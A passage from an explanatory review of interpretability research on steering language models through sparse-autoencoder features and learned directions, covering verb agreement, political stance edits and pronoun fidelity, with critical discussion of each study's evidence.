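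In a second version of the test, they edited the SAE's copy without adding the error back, and kept only prompts where the model preferred the right verb in both the original and the donor. With filtering, success rose to 34% for GPT-2 and 67% for Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-160M reached 16%, this time with edits at every token. Because several things changed at once, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. Edits did much worse on indirect object identification, the name task that Makelov and colleagues used. With filtering, the edits succeeded on 12% of prompts in GPT-2 and under 4% in every other model.

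### Why the standard ranking failed

The zeros in the first column are caused by massive activations, a few enormous entries in a language model's activations at certain tokens, often the first. These entries mostly help determine which tokens attention heads attend to. Because of them, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of all the variation in the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied.

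An SAE can reproduce the dominant direction, as it has to, in many ways. Suppose the activation is (10, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. One feature pointing along (1, 0) would be enough, but so would two features that contribute (5, 5) and (5, −5), because their second coordinates cancel. Removing the second feature leaves (5, 5), which has a large error in the second coordinate that the model never produces by itself. The feature looks very important because removing it does so much damage, although it may have nothing to do with any property of the text.

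Delisle and Tan found that such features fill the top of the standard ranking. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained with a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Their filter excludes every feature that points even slightly along the dominant direction, which removes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the active ones. In Gemma-2-2B, where this direction is less dominant, the standard ranking was already fine without the filter. When Delisle and Tan replaced each selected feature with its closest match in another SAE, the success rates barely changed.

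### Features that detect a property and features that produce it

Even a feature that clearly responds to a property may do nothing to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. They list the 20 words that a feature's direction promotes most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and compute two scores from this list:

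- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear on its own list.
- The output score measures how much the feature raises the probability of a word on the list, after the prompt "In my experience,", when steered by ten times the largest feature value at that point. It gives more weight to words that end up near the top of the model's ranking.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Steering it moderately had no visible effect on the topic, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Steering it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

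Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. In samples from every layer of two Gemma models, input features were common in the first half of the model and output features in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. A feature that activates on "Mary" may therefore be the wrong one to edit to change "she". However, the output score measures only whether a feature promotes words directly, so a feature that passes gender information to later layers could score near zero and still affect the pronoun.

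### When a label describes only part of a feature

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most and then steer it once to check the name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that testing one steering strength is not enough. The Gemma-2-2B feature they studied was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it is active when the model explains that it has no feelings. They added multiples of the feature's direction at every token and compared 36 answers per setting.

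At an edit strength of −200, about a quarter of the length of a typical activation, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Nobody would have predicted the shift to "we" from the feature's label. The text stayed as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe this as one voice replacing the other, which slightly overstates the result, since most answers still had a disclaimer.

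Such clean cases seem rare. On Qwen3-1.7B, a similar feature turned disclaimers into musings, but only 12 of 96 answers at that setting avoided heavy repetition. A screen of the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to the text breaking down at the edit strengths where a new voice might appear.

Suppressing any one of three Qwen features related to philosophy and the self left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three together sometimes produced a recipe with the right layout and meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 after edits of about the same size in random directions. They appeared in none of the 360 answers produced after suppressing five other sets of three features. So when removing one feature has no side effects, other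 features may be compensating for its loss.

### Features that act at earlier tokens

A feature can also be active at a token that researchers don't examine. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested common methods that find features by correlating their values with the model's answer. They compared the predicted effects with those of real edits in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks including factual recall and arithmetic.

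About a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models had essentially no predicted effect when probed at the last token, but the gradients indicated that removing any one of them at every token except the first would change the answer. Almost none of these features are ever active at the last token. In a pronoun prompt, a gender feature might be active only at "David", so a probe at the last token would miss it. De Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by editing at the subject.

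Looking at every token would solve only part of the problem, because a value can predict the output without affecting it. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to determine from ordinary prompts how the model would respond to an edit that moves an activation in a direction it never normally varies in.

Gradients do provide that information, because they are computed from the model itself and not from a pattern across prompts. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, a gradient-based estimate correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of the cases where its likelihood changed. The probe was right in only 17% to 35%, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. But the gradient-based estimate was badly off for most features once steering reached five times a feature's highest observed value.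 Gradients are therefore useful for choosing candidates, but strong edits need to be run to determine their effects.

### SAE steering against simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and others published in 2025, compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. SAEs did poorly. Arad and colleagues argued that this was partly because the features were poorly selected, and reran the test on Gemma-2-9B after discarding features with low output scores. The table compares their results with the published results for edits at layers 20 and 31. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction from examples of the concept.

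| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before any filtering. At layer 31, rerunning without the filter raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter then added 0.083. They suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge may explain the first increase. Filtering also drops concepts whose features scored badly, so the SAE averages cover an easier set of concepts than the other averages do.

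Jørgensen and Hansen got SAEs close to LoRA's score in 2026 by using labelled data. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Prompting still did better. They took LoRA's score from the original benchmark but tested SAEs on different concepts, all of them topics that already had a well-matched feature. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original benchmark, which suggests that they were easier. Needing labelled examples also removes much of the advantage SAEs have over directions learned directly from labels.

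The two studies disagree somewhat about what makes a feature useful. Jørgensen and Hansen also used the output score, but dropping it made only a modest difference when the labels were good. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it useful mainly in research, for testing whether a feature's label matches what the feature does.

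## Edits that reverse a political stance

Researchers have also tried to edit the political stance a model expresses. They push the model's activations along a direction that separates left-wing from right-wing text, and check whether it opposes a policy it would otherwise have supported. These edits change what the model writes, but nobody has measured how often they reverse its stance.

### Scoring a stance

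A pronoun is one token, so an experiment can measure a flip by comparing two logits, but a stance builds up over a passage. Medicare for All, for example, is a proposal for public health insurance covering every American. If a model continues "Medicare for All would" with "be", a reader still can't tell whether the text supports or opposes the proposal, and no pair of logits at that point would show it.

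A text can support a policy strongly, support it with reservations, list the arguments on both sides, or contradict itself, so calculating a flip rate requires a rule for each case. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, the obvious rule is to count a flip when the rating crosses 4. This counts a move from 3 to 5 but not an equally large move from 1 to 3.

Researchers can get the logit difference back by making the model choose between "agree" and "disagree", but this excludes balanced answers. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, suggests that forced choice may be why so many studies find that language models lean left. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced text for all 84 open-ended prompts. A model that leans one way under forced choice may well give both sides in open-ended text.

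Refusals cause a similar problem. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered 256 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the total. It then placed the model's answers on a political compass, averaging over 11 paraphrases of the prompt. In English, the answers moved towards the target ideology under every paraphrase. In other languages, the edit made the model more likely to give no valid answer, which a position on the compass can't represent.

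A person or another model has to judge the stance of open-ended text, without being told which edit produced it. The text should also be compared with output from the unedited model, because stance can shift for unrelated reasons. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models with no edits to their activations produced their own versions of human-written texts, and a classifier judged the stance of both versions. In five sets of results on gun control, between 15% and 37% of the texts against it came out in favour, while under 2% of those in favour came out against. If a steering experiment moved 30% of such texts to the left, that alone would therefore be little evidence that the edit caused the shift.

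### Steering with lawmakers' voting records

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) took the most care over scoring, in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They used DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For each of 552 politicians, they gave a model a prompt ending "In 2019, [name] said that" and recorded the output of every attention head. They then trained a linear probe on each head to predict the politician's score.

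The best probes ranked politicians they hadn't been trained on with a correlation of about 0.85 in each of three 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna). With shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. They also predicted the slant of American news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. They did worse on 411 political parties from other countries, where the correlation was 0.53 overall, about 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia, and negative in some places. So the probes probably detect the American version of left and right.

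To steer a model, Kim and colleagues changed each chosen head's output *x* to

*x′* = *x* + *ασθ*

where *θ* is the vector of the probe's coefficients, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* should make the text more conservative. They applied the edit at every generated token, to between 16 and 96 of the model's 1,024 heads. Each head has its own *θ*, so this "political direction" is really as many as 96 directions. The printed formula doesn't scale *θ* to length one, which means that an *α* of 20 is not the same as 20 standard deviations.

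Each model wrote one essay for every combination of nine issues, six numbers of heads and seven strengths, or 1,134 essays altogether. Every essay began "Regarding [issue], I believe that", so that the model had to give an opinion. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, rated each essay from 1 to 7 without being told the strength. To check these ratings, ten people (three Democrats, three Republicans and four independents) rated 21 of Llama's essays. Their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

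When Kim and colleagues edited at least 64 heads, the correlation between *α* and the rating was 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. The edits did affect the ratings, but even in Llama, *α* left nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained. They worked most reliably on essays about immigration and abortion, and least reliably on essays about free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues don't report how many essays crossed the midpoint of the scale. Before any edit, all three models' essays were liberal on average, so making an essay conservative usually required a larger change in its rating.

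Some of the printed essays show why a rating can move without the stance reversing. Unedited Llama favoured same-sex marriage. At *α* = 20 it wrote that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice, and then that marriage is between a man and a woman, but a judge has to give the whole text a single rating. On the ADVANCE Act, an American nuclear energy law that postdates the model's training data, the essays supported the law at both −20 and +20. The liberal version stressed communities harmed by environmental damage, and the conservative version stressed dependence on Russia and China. The correlation for this law was still 0.48 because the judge rated the writer's ideology, not support for the law. The stance reversed more clearly on a car workers' strike, where the essay sympathised with the strikers at −20 and called the strike unnecessary at +20.

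Steering towards liberal positions also made essays on some issues longer, especially those on gun control and climate change. At steering strengths beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent.

There was no test with random directions, but one comparison partly makes up for this. In Llama, editing heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.54 with the rating, while editing heads in the last 11 gave −0.02. A large edit to many heads is evidently not enough to change the slant. The late heads did carry political information, since one in layer 26 was among Llama's ten most predictive, with a correlation of 0.84. This is another case where a probe can decode a property from a part of the model where editing it has no effect.

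### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for one direction in the residual stream instead of many directions in separate heads. Tam used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with the author's party. Tam argues that tweets are a better guide than votes because a language model produces language, and tweets show how partisans use it.

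Tam used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers long. When Tam asked the model directly for the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then recorded the residual stream at the last token of every tweet and trained a logistic regression probe at each layer. Tam scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and stayed above that in all later layers.

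Tam chose layer 18 for the edits because an edit at the last layer, which had a slightly higher AUC, would have no later layers to act through. Ahmad and colleagues' pronoun edit had this weakness. At layer 18, the probe's direction separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation, and the parties' averages along it were 1.94 standard deviations apart. The difference between the parties' average activations gave a direction with an AUC of only 0.715.

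Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each politician's tweets in the same fold. If the tweets were split at random, some of the probe's accuracy could have come from individual politicians' habits. Kim and colleagues avoided this by testing on politicians who weren't in the probe's training data.

While the model was writing, Tam either removed the activation's component along the partisan direction or pushed the activation left or right along it by 15% to 30% of the activation's length. That is a large push, since a typical activation in a space of 4,096 dimensions extends only about 1/64 of its length, or 1.6%, along a random direction. The partisan direction isn't random, and activations may naturally vary more along it, but the paper doesn't compare the push with this natural variation.

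### The published completions

Tam tested 150 prompts on contested issues and printed the completions for five of them:

| Prompt | Size of push | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | 15% | Against: a step back for patient care | For: fairer, and covers every American | Against: a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | 20% | Mixed: helps low-paid workers but may cost jobs | For: raises pay for about 41 million workers | Against: costs the average family about $1,200 a year |
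| Repealing Obamacare would | 20% | Against repeal: a public health crisis | Against repeal: reckless | Against repeal: higher costs for people who are already ill |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | 20% | Against: a disaster for democracy | Against: a grave threat to democracy | Mixed: a power grab by Trump, but Congress may lawfully add seats |
| Bernie Sanders represents | 30% | Vermont in the Senate | The progressive wing of his party | The radical left, though a moderate in Vermont |

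The minimum wage prompt shows the clearest reversal. Pushing the model one way produces support, pushing it the other way produces opposition, and the answer in between is balanced. The stance on Medicare for All also reverses between left and right, at the smallest push tested. But the completion is already against the policy with the direction removed, so the push to the right may have changed only the tone.

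All three completions about Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, are against repeal. Tam classes this as a change of register, meaning that the style changes but the position doesn't. The push to the left produced a quotation from a Democratic politician, and the push to the right produced text that cited medical charities.

On the Supreme Court, steering produced nearly the opposite of the expected stances. The left of the Democratic Party proposed adding seats to the court in 2020, yet steering left produced a warning against the idea. Steering right produced text that blamed the idea on Trump and then defended its legality. Tam acknowledges in *The Neutral Mask* that steering sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa.

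Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that reliably detect a concept but promote its opposite when added to the model's activations. Detecting these directions and reversing their sign improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that steering toward "right" on the probe's scale will move the text to the political right. The partisan direction doesn't seem to be inverted in general, since it behaves as expected on the minimum wage, but its effect may depend on the topic.

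Tam also describes the edit's strength in two different ways, as a share of the activation's length and as proportional to the activation's existing value along the direction. Under the second description, a positive push would exaggerate whichever side the activation was already on, moving a Democratic-leaning prompt further left. The edit probably used the activation's length, because a 15% increase in a small value seems too weak to produce the printed completions.

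Removing the direction was meant to make the text neutral, which worked for the prompt about Bernie Sanders but not for the one about Medicare. Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread over its weights, that partisanship may take up more than one dimension, or that later layers may rebuild the signal. In the discussion, Tam also lists "Packing the Supreme Court is" as a prompt that kept a left-leaning framing after ablation. The table has a slightly different wording of this prompt, with a completion that opposes adding seats, so the description is wrong if it refers to that prompt.

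### Invented quotations

Many of the completions attribute their claims to real people and organisations. The criticism of Medicare for All was written as a quotation from Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman, and included a figure for the tax increase. The warning about the Supreme Court was written as a remark by Barack Obama at a party fundraiser. Tam couldn't trace any of these statements to the people named. Across the 150 prompts, pushes to the left also produced made-up statements attributed to Anthony Fauci, other doctors and a Democratic senator.

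Tam considers this the most serious effect of the edit and argues that the direction carries enough information to match speakers to their political side. The match is imperfect, since pushes to the right also produced the name of Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher who is not a spokesman for conservatives. The model also invented a newspaper byline when the direction had been removed, so it can make up sources without a partisan push. Measuring how much steering adds would require counting invented sources in unedited completions as well.

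The edit also affected answers to some non-political questions. Asked where to move in the US, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other inexpensive cities after a push to the right. Not every answer leaned in the direction of the push. After a push to the right, the model named affordable housing and jobs with a living wage among the challenges facing young people. Tam counts a question about which car to buy as unaffected, although one answer recommended a Honda and the other listed a Tesla and a Toyota Prius. Answers evidently vary between runs for reasons unrelated to politics.

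### The missing comparisons

*The Amplifying Mirror* describes its effects as "systematic and predictable" but gives no reversal rate, so it isn't known how many of the 150 prompts gave results like those for the minimum wage and how many gave results like those for Obamacare. It also reports no test with random directions and no scoring by a judge who didn't know which edit had produced the text. Because it doesn't include what the model writes without an edit, even the clear contrasts show only that edits in opposite directions lead to different text, not that either edit reversed the model's original stance.

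*Hidden Commitment* (2026) ran a test that would be useful for political stances, but on a non-political choice. It steered a Qwen model along a direction for which of two documents the model relies on in its answer. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of 200 cases. Steering one way raised this to 74.7% of the cases with a clear answer, with 41 flips in the intended direction and one against it. Steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%, with 35 flips in the intended direction and one against it. Steering along random directions left the rate between 51.0% and 52.3%.

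*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used steering to try to add or remove negation in two Gemma models. Random vectors of the same length as the learned one never added a negation, but in Chinese they removed one in up to 8% of cases. Damage to a model can make it drop a "not", which can reverse the stance of a sentence. An experiment on political stance would need to subtract these flips from its total.

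### One direction made of several topics

To see what the partisan direction consists of, Tam also trained an SAE with 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. At layer 18, a probe on these features reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for a probe on the original activations, so the features capture most of the partisan signal.

Of the ten features that mattered most to the probe, Tam could interpret five as political content:

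| Feature | What its top tweets have in common | Party of its top 30 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy | 30 Republican |
| 27699 | Republican criticism of the other side | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 19268 | Voting rights and progressive legislation | 30 Democratic |
| 12677 | Abortion and guns, as matters of social justice | 28 Democratic |

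Another feature, 7612, responds to angry language from either party. Its top 30 tweets split 16 to 14.

"A single feature" is therefore a misleading name for what Tam edited. The edit pushes the model along one direction, but that direction combines several subjects, a tone of voice and the habit of attacking whoever is in office, so the edit adds some of each. It may give the model a partisan speaker to imitate, and the opinion on Medicare may come from imitating that speaker. The invented quotations fit this explanation, as do the medical charities on Obamacare, which suggest a change of voice without a change of position.

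The gap between the AUCs of 0.945 and 0.715 is weaker evidence of complexity than Tam takes it to be. Suppose party adds +1 or −1 to the first coordinate of an activation, and something unrelated, such as tweet length, adds the same random amount *n* to both coordinates. The activation is then (±1 + *n*, *n*). The difference between the parties' averages lies along the first coordinate, where *n* blurs the two groups. If *n* has a standard deviation of 2.5, the AUC there is about 0.71. A probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which cancels *n* and separates the parties perfectly, even though party affects only one coordinate. But steering along the probe's direction also lowers the unrelated second coordinate. It would be useful to know whether the difference in averages steers the model better, despite its lower AUC.

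*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns a separate vector for each of several political dimensions, using pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topic. Separate vectors should make it easier to tell whether an edit meant for one issue also affects another. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) calls for more research on how such social dimensions interact inside a model.

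### Before and after preference training

*The Neutral Mask* compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model, which was trained only to continue text. The Instruct model was also trained to follow instructions and to favour answers that people rate highly (preference training). Tam attributes the differences between the models to preference training, but the comparison can't separate its effects from those of instruction training.

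Tam gave both models 84 prompts, most of them about politics, history or science, and measured the layer 18 activations along the partisan direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| SAE features active on at least one prompt | 706 | 244 |

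The base model's writing was partisan, but the political side it favored changed with the prompt. It called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and Trump's first term a disaster for the environment. The Instruct model described both neutrally. Tam's five political features were inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. They weren't very active in the base model either. Feature 9036 was active on one prompt and feature 12677 on six, including questions about breakfast and buying a car.

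The probe came from the Instruct model, so, as Tam notes, the base model's scores can't be read as political positions. The prompt format may also have narrowed the range of the Instruct model's scores. The base model continued the sentence in the prompt, but the Instruct model began a new one ("Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform"), which suggests that it received the prompts as user messages. In that format, the last token before the answer is the same for every prompt. If Tam took the activations from that token, they would look more alike regardless of training.

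The Instruct model's average score of 0.169 didn't correspond to right-leaning text. Tam traces most of it (0.114) to the SAE's constant term, which he explains as the average score of the congressional tweets. But the reported averages are −0.086 for Democrats' tweets and 0.080 for Republicans', so no mixture of the two could average 0.114. Much of the rest comes from a feature that responds to numbered lists and formal reports, a style that happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

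The offset may help explain the uneven ablations in *The Amplifying Mirror*. If the model's ordinary score is about 0.17, setting it to zero moves the model towards the Democratic side by about the distance between the two parties' average tweets. Replacing the score with the model's own average would have been more neutral.

Tam then steered both models by adding multiples of individual SAE features at layer 18, with 12 prompts and 360 outputs per model. The unedited base model completed "DEI programs in the federal government are" by calling the diversity, equity and inclusion programs a good idea. With feature 9036 added at the highest strength, it called them "a joke". This is the best-documented stance reversal in either paper, because it comes from one SAE feature and the unedited text is available for comparison. But it is only one prompt, and the edit raised the partisan score by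 1.46, about nine times the gap between the average Democratic and Republican tweets. The Instruct model still described the programs neutrally under the same edit, and neither model changed its advice on cooking a steak.

Tam concludes that training leaves the partisan direction in place but stops it from affecting the text. Tam argues this partly on the grounds that the edits shifted the partisan score equally in both models, but that is true by definition, because adding a fixed vector changes the score by a fixed amount in any model. The edits' different effects on the two models' text are better evidence, although the paper prints only a few examples and again reports no comparison with random directions.

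"Cuts" is also too strong, since *The Amplifying Mirror* changed the same Instruct model's text by pushing the model along the whole direction. A weakened connection would fit both papers. So would a difference in format, if the same direction affects the text in one format and barely affects it in the other. The completions in *The Amplifying Mirror* continue the prompt's sentence like a newspaper column, whereas those in *The Neutral Mask* read like replies to a user.

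## What happens when the prompt is rearranged

Researchers tested most of the edits described so far on prompts much like the ones that had produced them. A prompt can change in several ways, and an edit may survive one change but not another. It helps to keep four of them apart:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New words, same template | The technician said that | The electrician said that |
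| New template | The technician said that | According to the technician, |
| Reordered clauses | The technician was tired. The customer was cheerful. | The customer was cheerful. The technician was tired. |
| Added sentence about someone else | The technician was tired. | The technician was tired. The customer was cheerful. |

Most of the evidence on edits comes from prompts with new words or new templates. Arora and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues put new words into the same sentence patterns. Makelov and colleagues also tried their name-order direction on new templates, as Delisle and Tan did for verb agreement. None of these experiments compared a prompt about one person with the same prompt with a second person added.

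### One added sentence

In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models reuse the pronoun that a text has already given a person, a task they call pronoun fidelity. For example, after "The technician thought that he had been having a bad day", the model should fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair" with "he". They tested 37 versions of language models on their dataset, RUFF, which has over five million prompts. When the text mentioned only one person, the models mostly reused the right pronoun, but they did significantly worse with "she", singular "they" and newer pronouns such as "xe" than with "he".

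Adding one sentence about somebody else, such as "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply," makes the task much harder for models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier study's finding of a 34% drop in accuracy. People make almost no mistakes on the same prompts.

Trinley and colleagues then measured ten more recent models, whose average accuracy fell from 78.9% to 58.4%. The table shows accuracy for five of them before and after the customer's sentence is added, rounded to whole percentages.

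| Model | All prompts | Answer "he" | Answer "she" | Answer "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 61 → 24 | 100 → 97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90 → 49 | 91 → 51 | 90 → 33 | 90 → 62 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70 → 46 | 98 → 99 | 80 → 33 | 31 → 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 → 80 | 96 → 89 | 90 → 71 | 95 → 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93 → 82 | 96 → 78 | 98 → 85 | 86 → 84 |

The customer's pronoun always differs from the technician's, so a model that repeated the latest pronoun would score 0%. No model scores close to that. The smaller Llama still gets nearly every "they" right and most of the other pronouns wrong, and OLMo-2-7B does the same with "he". At least part of the failure therefore looks like defaulting to one pronoun.

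For these multiple-choice results, the prompt ends with a question and the options "he", "she" and "they" in random order, and the score compares only those three words. "The most recent pronoun" below means the last one in the story, since the options come later.

### Three hypotheses and three datasets

A model could arrive at "he" for the technician in at least three ways:

- **Binding:** it links the technician to the pronoun in the story and retrieves the two together.
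- **Recency:** it repeats the last pronoun in the story.
- **Stereotype:** it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, whatever the story says.

Binding, recency and stereotype all give "he" in the short prompt, so an edit that flips the answer can't show which of them it changed. Trinley and colleagues built three datasets of 14,400 items to distinguish them. Each item pairs a base prompt with a source prompt for a swap. In the source prompt, two of the hypotheses predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one. The table gives the predictions for the printed examples in the order binding, recency, stereotype.

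| Dataset | Base | Source | Hypothesis that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR | they, she, he | she, she, he | Stereotype |
| GS | they, she, he | he, she, he | Recency |
| RS | they, he, he | she, he, he | Binding |

Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS, the search that also learns how many dimensions to swap, to train a subspace for each hypothesis in six models of up to 13 billion parameters. They don't report how many dimensions the subspaces had. Each subspace was tested on the dataset where its hypothesis stands out. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was between 0.52 and 0.93 for binding, 0.70 and 0.89 for recency, and 0.38 and 0.95 for stereotype. They conclude that all three mechanisms are active in every model.

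The binding result is the most convincing of these. In the printed RS example, a successful swap has to produce "she". None of the three hypotheses predicts "she" for the base prompt, so the answer must come from the source. Five of the six models score 0.75 or more, and Gemma-2-9B scores 0.52. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 0.33.

The other two tests are easier to pass by accident. All the printed source prompts lack the customer's sentence, yet two of them have a recency label that matches the customer in the base. If the labels come from the base, a swap that leaves a recency-driven answer unchanged counts as a success. The stereotype test has a similar problem, because the base and source examples name the same occupation, so there is no different stereotype to transfer. The word "stereotype" also fits some models poorly. OLMo-2-1B prefers "he" for all 60 occupations,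 including nurses, and Qwen2.5-7B does for nearly all of them, so a subspace that always pushed towards "he" would do well.

### Moving a subspace to another dataset

Trinley and colleagues next froze one subspace per hypothesis and scored it on all three datasets. This tested whether each subspace transfers between prompts that share a template but differ in how the pronouns line up.

| Model | Subspace | GS | RS | GR |
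|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Binding | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | Stereotype | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Recency | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| | Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| | Recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binding | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| | Stereotype | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Recency | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The recency subspace in Gemma-2-9B scores nearly perfectly on one dataset but 0.00 on another, GR. A swap with no consistent effect would probably still produce the predicted pronoun occasionally, so 0.00 suggests that this one reliably produced a different pronoun. Recency can still be edited in GR prompts, since a subspace that Trinley and colleagues trained on GR scored 1.00 in the same model. Either the two datasets need different directions or the two tests count different answers as correct, and the paper doesn't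 make clear which.

Recency has the best score on GS in all six models. Binding and stereotype tend to rise and fall together, and Trinley and colleagues treat them as one overlapping subspace. The results support that, since the binding subspace isn't the best in any model even on RS, which should favour it. This is decent evidence for two separable signals, one tied to the occupation and one to the last pronoun, but not for the three separable subspaces that the paper's conclusion again lists.

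### Why a flip can fail when a second person appears

To see how the signals combine, Trinley and colleagues give each pronoun a score:

score(pronoun) = *w*_B (if binding predicts it) + *w*_R (if recency predicts it) + *w*_S (if stereotype predicts it)

A softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that binding has a weight of 2, recency 4 and stereotype 1. The base prompt is the technician prompt with "he", and the source is the same prompt with "she". The edit copies the bound pronoun and the most recent pronoun from the source but leaves the stereotype unchanged.

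| Prompt | he | she | they | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician only, before the edit | 7 | 0 | 0 | he |
| Technician only, after the edit | 1 | 6 | 0 | she |
| Customer ("they") added, before the edit | 3 | 0 | 4 | they |
| Customer ("they") added, after the edit | 1 | 2 | 4 | they |

When the prompt mentions only the technician, the edit moves 6 points from "he" to "she", because the bound pronoun and the latest pronoun are the same word. When the customer's sentence follows, the latest pronoun is "they" in both the base and the source, so the edit can change only the binding signal. That signal is worth 2 points, and "they" stays ahead. An edit that carried only the recency signal would still flip the short prompt (4 against 3) but would have no effect on the long one.

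The logit difference alone would not show this failure. In the long prompt it falls from 3 to −1, but the model answers "they" both before and after the edit, and the edit raises the probability of "they" from 72% to 84%.

Edits that set a fixed value could fail differently. The tag-question edit by Ahmad and colleagues sets several directions to their feminine averages at the last token, without reference to a particular person. In a prompt about a technician and a customer, it might push towards "she" whichever of them the pronoun referred to, though nobody appears to have tested this.

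### How much the three signals account for

Trinley and colleagues fitted this formula to all ten models and report that it accounts for 91% to 99.5% of their behaviour. The figure is a Jensen–Shannon similarity, not the share of answers the formula gets right. It equals 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 when they have no overlap. If the formula gives "he" 60%, "she" 30% and "they" 10%, and the model gives "he" 30%, "she" 60% and "they" 10%, the most likely answers differ but the similarity is still 0.93.

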